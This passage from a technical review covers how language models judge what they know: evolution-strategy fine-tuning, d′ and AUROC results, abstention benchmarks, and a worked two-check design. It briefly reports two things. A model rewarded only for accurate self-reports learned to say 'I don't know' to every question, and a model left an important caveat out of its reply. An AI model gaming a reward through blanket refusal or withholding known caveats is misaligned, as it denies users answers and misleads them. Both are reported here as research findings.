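*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also rewards knowledge and judgment jointly. The model answers a question in one conversation, and in another it says whether it knows the answer. It earns a point for a right answer and a point for a self-report that matches its performance. Because the reward depends on two separate conversations, the researchers avoided ordinary gradient training and used an evolution strategy:

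1. Make N copies of the model, and add different random noise, εᵢ, to the weights of each.
2. Score each copy by its total reward, and rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the result Fᵢ.
3. Move the original weights, θ, towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

θ_new = θ + (α / N)(F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)

4. Repeat from the new weights. The number α sets the size of each move.

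Both rewards are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the self-report, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question, which made its own failure easy to predict. With smaller training updates, it still answered some questions, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 36%.

With the joint reward, AUROC on trivia rose to about 0.75 in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, from 0.67, 0.60 and 0.68. The paper's main measure is d′, which is

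d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where H is how often the model claims to know the answers it gets right, F is how often it claims to know the ones it gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the published figures imply that H was about 71% and F about 31% after training, which gives a d′ of 1.02. It had been 0.29.

Training the self-report also changed what the models did. The researchers gave the models a prompt that was not used in training, which asked for either an answer or "I don't know". The 3-billion-parameter model's choice to answer or abstain matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 60% to 67%.

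Other kinds of training can improve abstention scores without improving self-knowledge. R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, raised the score of the smallest Qwen base model on R-Tuning's own measure from 15% to 93%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The model's self-reports matched its performance 78% of the time. Because it answered only 21% of the questions correctly, always saying it didn't know would have matched 79% of the time. But R-Tuning had not trained the model on this kind of self-report, so the low d′ may partly reflect an unfamiliar request.

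Calibration fine-tuning had a similarly uneven effect. In a model of the same size, it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 80 percentage points to 8, but AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, meaning the model became only slightly better at telling which answers were wrong.

Accurate self-reports can also be a poor guide to abstention when a model can answer almost every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d′ of 0.95 on the same trivia and answered 93% of the questions correctly. It marked 18% of them as unknown but answered 82% of those correctly. Abstaining on every question it marked as unknown would have raised the accuracy of its answers only from 93% to about 96%.

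The researchers also tested whether the improvement extended to new knowledge. They taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. This raised its accuracy on them from 1% to 52% but left d′ at about 0.2. Joint training on ordinary trivia then raised d′ to 0.65, although the model had never practised judging its knowledge of the invented events.

They argue that this rules out cue familiarity, because nothing in pretraining could have made the events familiar. However, fine-tuning could have made them familiar. If the test included both halves of the set, as an accuracy of about 50% suggests, the model's claims to know or not know an answer could have depended on whether it had seen the question in fine-tuning. Showing the model some of the questions repeatedly without their answers, as in Schunn and colleagues' blank trials, would test whether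 familiarity explains the result.

### How often frontier models abstain

Several leading models now abstain far more than their predecessors did a year ago. Artificial Analysis tests models, without web search or other sources, on questions about law, health, business, science, software and other subjects. When the company launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). That month's leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it did not get right (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*).

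In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

The most knowledgeable model was not the one that abstained best. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 and Fable 5.1 scored 46. If a is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, then

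net score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

which allows the missing figures to be calculated:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Accuracy when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

The better model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Carbon has the higher net score, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point.

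The hallucination rate can be misleading because it can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 10 errors out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it makes the same 10 errors. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for hallucination rate, and this effect could be part of the reason. A model can also get a very low rate by declining nearly everything. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

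Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on the public questions from this test. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. A lower criterion for answering would produce much the same pattern, but the two models may also differ in what they know.

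Anthropic also found signs of the gap between what a model represents and what it tells the user. It used a tool that translates a model's activations into text to examine conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the model seemed to treat a caveat as important but left it out of its reply. These conversations don't show how often this happens, because they were selected for having gone wrong and most came from an early version of the model.

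Benchmarks have begun to give developers a reason to care about abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoidance of hallucination at 5%. A wrong guess therefore lowers a model's score on the index compared with abstaining.

### Combining two checks

A system could check separately whether the model recognizes a name and whether it can answer the particular question. The first check would reject unfamiliar names, as the low criterion does in Atkinson and Juola's model. The second would use signals from the end of the question or from a draft answer.

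Suppose such a system receives 1,000 questions, 400 about names the model doesn't know and 600 about names it knows. Without the familiarity check, the model would get all 400 questions about unknown names wrong, and 180 of the 600 about known names. The check rejects 90% of the questions about unknown names and 5% of those about known names, so 40 questions about unknown names and 570 about known names get through. The model would answer 399 of these 610 questions correctly and 211 incorrectly, and 171 of the errors would be about known names.

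The second check rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, which leaves about 339 right and 63 wrong. The table compares this with simpler designs.

| Design | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 420 | 580 | 42% | 100% |
| Familiarity check only | 399 | 211 | 65% | 61% |
| Second check only | 357 | 174 | 67% | 53% |
| Both checks | 339 | 63 | 84% | 40% |

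Adding the second check to the first removes 148 wrong answers but also 60 right ones. If a right answer earns one point, adding the second check raises the total score whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 60/148, or about 0.4 points.

The figures are illustrative, and they assume that the familiarity check is equally likely to reject a known name whether or not the model can answer the question. The most important assumption is that the two checks make independent errors. For any wrong answer,

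P(passes both) = P(passes first) × P(passes second, given that it passed first)

The example uses 30% for the last term, which is the second check's error rate over all wrong answers. That is justified only if the second check works as well on questions the first check got wrong as on other questions, and as well on known names as on unknown ones.

Suppose instead that the second check also relies mostly on familiarity. It might still catch 70% of all 580 wrong answers, or 406, but 380 of those could be about unknown names. It would catch only 26 of the 180 wrong answers about known names. If the first check also missed the other 20 wrong answers about unknown names, the system would give about 166 wrong answers. Its accuracy would be 67%, no better than with the second check alone.

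Other assumptions also look optimistic compared with measured results. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature was active on only 55% of new song titles in Gemma 2 9B. The fully trained judgment in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* rejected 57% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers | Questions answered |
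|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 339 | 63 | 84% | 40% |
| First check rejects only 55% of unknown names | 339 | 105 | 76% | 44% |
| Second check rejects 57% of wrong and 18% of right answers | 326 | 91 | 78% | 42% |
| Second check relies mostly on familiarity | 339 | 166 | 67% | 51% |

The main risk in combining the checks is that both will accept the same wrong answers, and there is reason to expect some overlap. The trained judgment rose when researchers added related words to the prompt, and it was higher for wrong answers that the model gave consistently. When a model is wrong about a well-known name, the prompt will often contain related words and the model will often repeat the same wrong answer. The familiarity check would accept the name, and the trained judgment would be most likely to accept the wrong answer when the model firmly believed it.

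Developers can measure how much the two checks overlap by testing the second only on questions that pass the first. They could also train the second check only on questions about familiar names, choosing the questions so that the model gets half of them wrong. Familiarity would then barely help predict errors, and the check would have to rely on another signal, such as the output of the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built from components that promote answering or abstaining. Questions with a false premise or a missing detail would need their own training examples.
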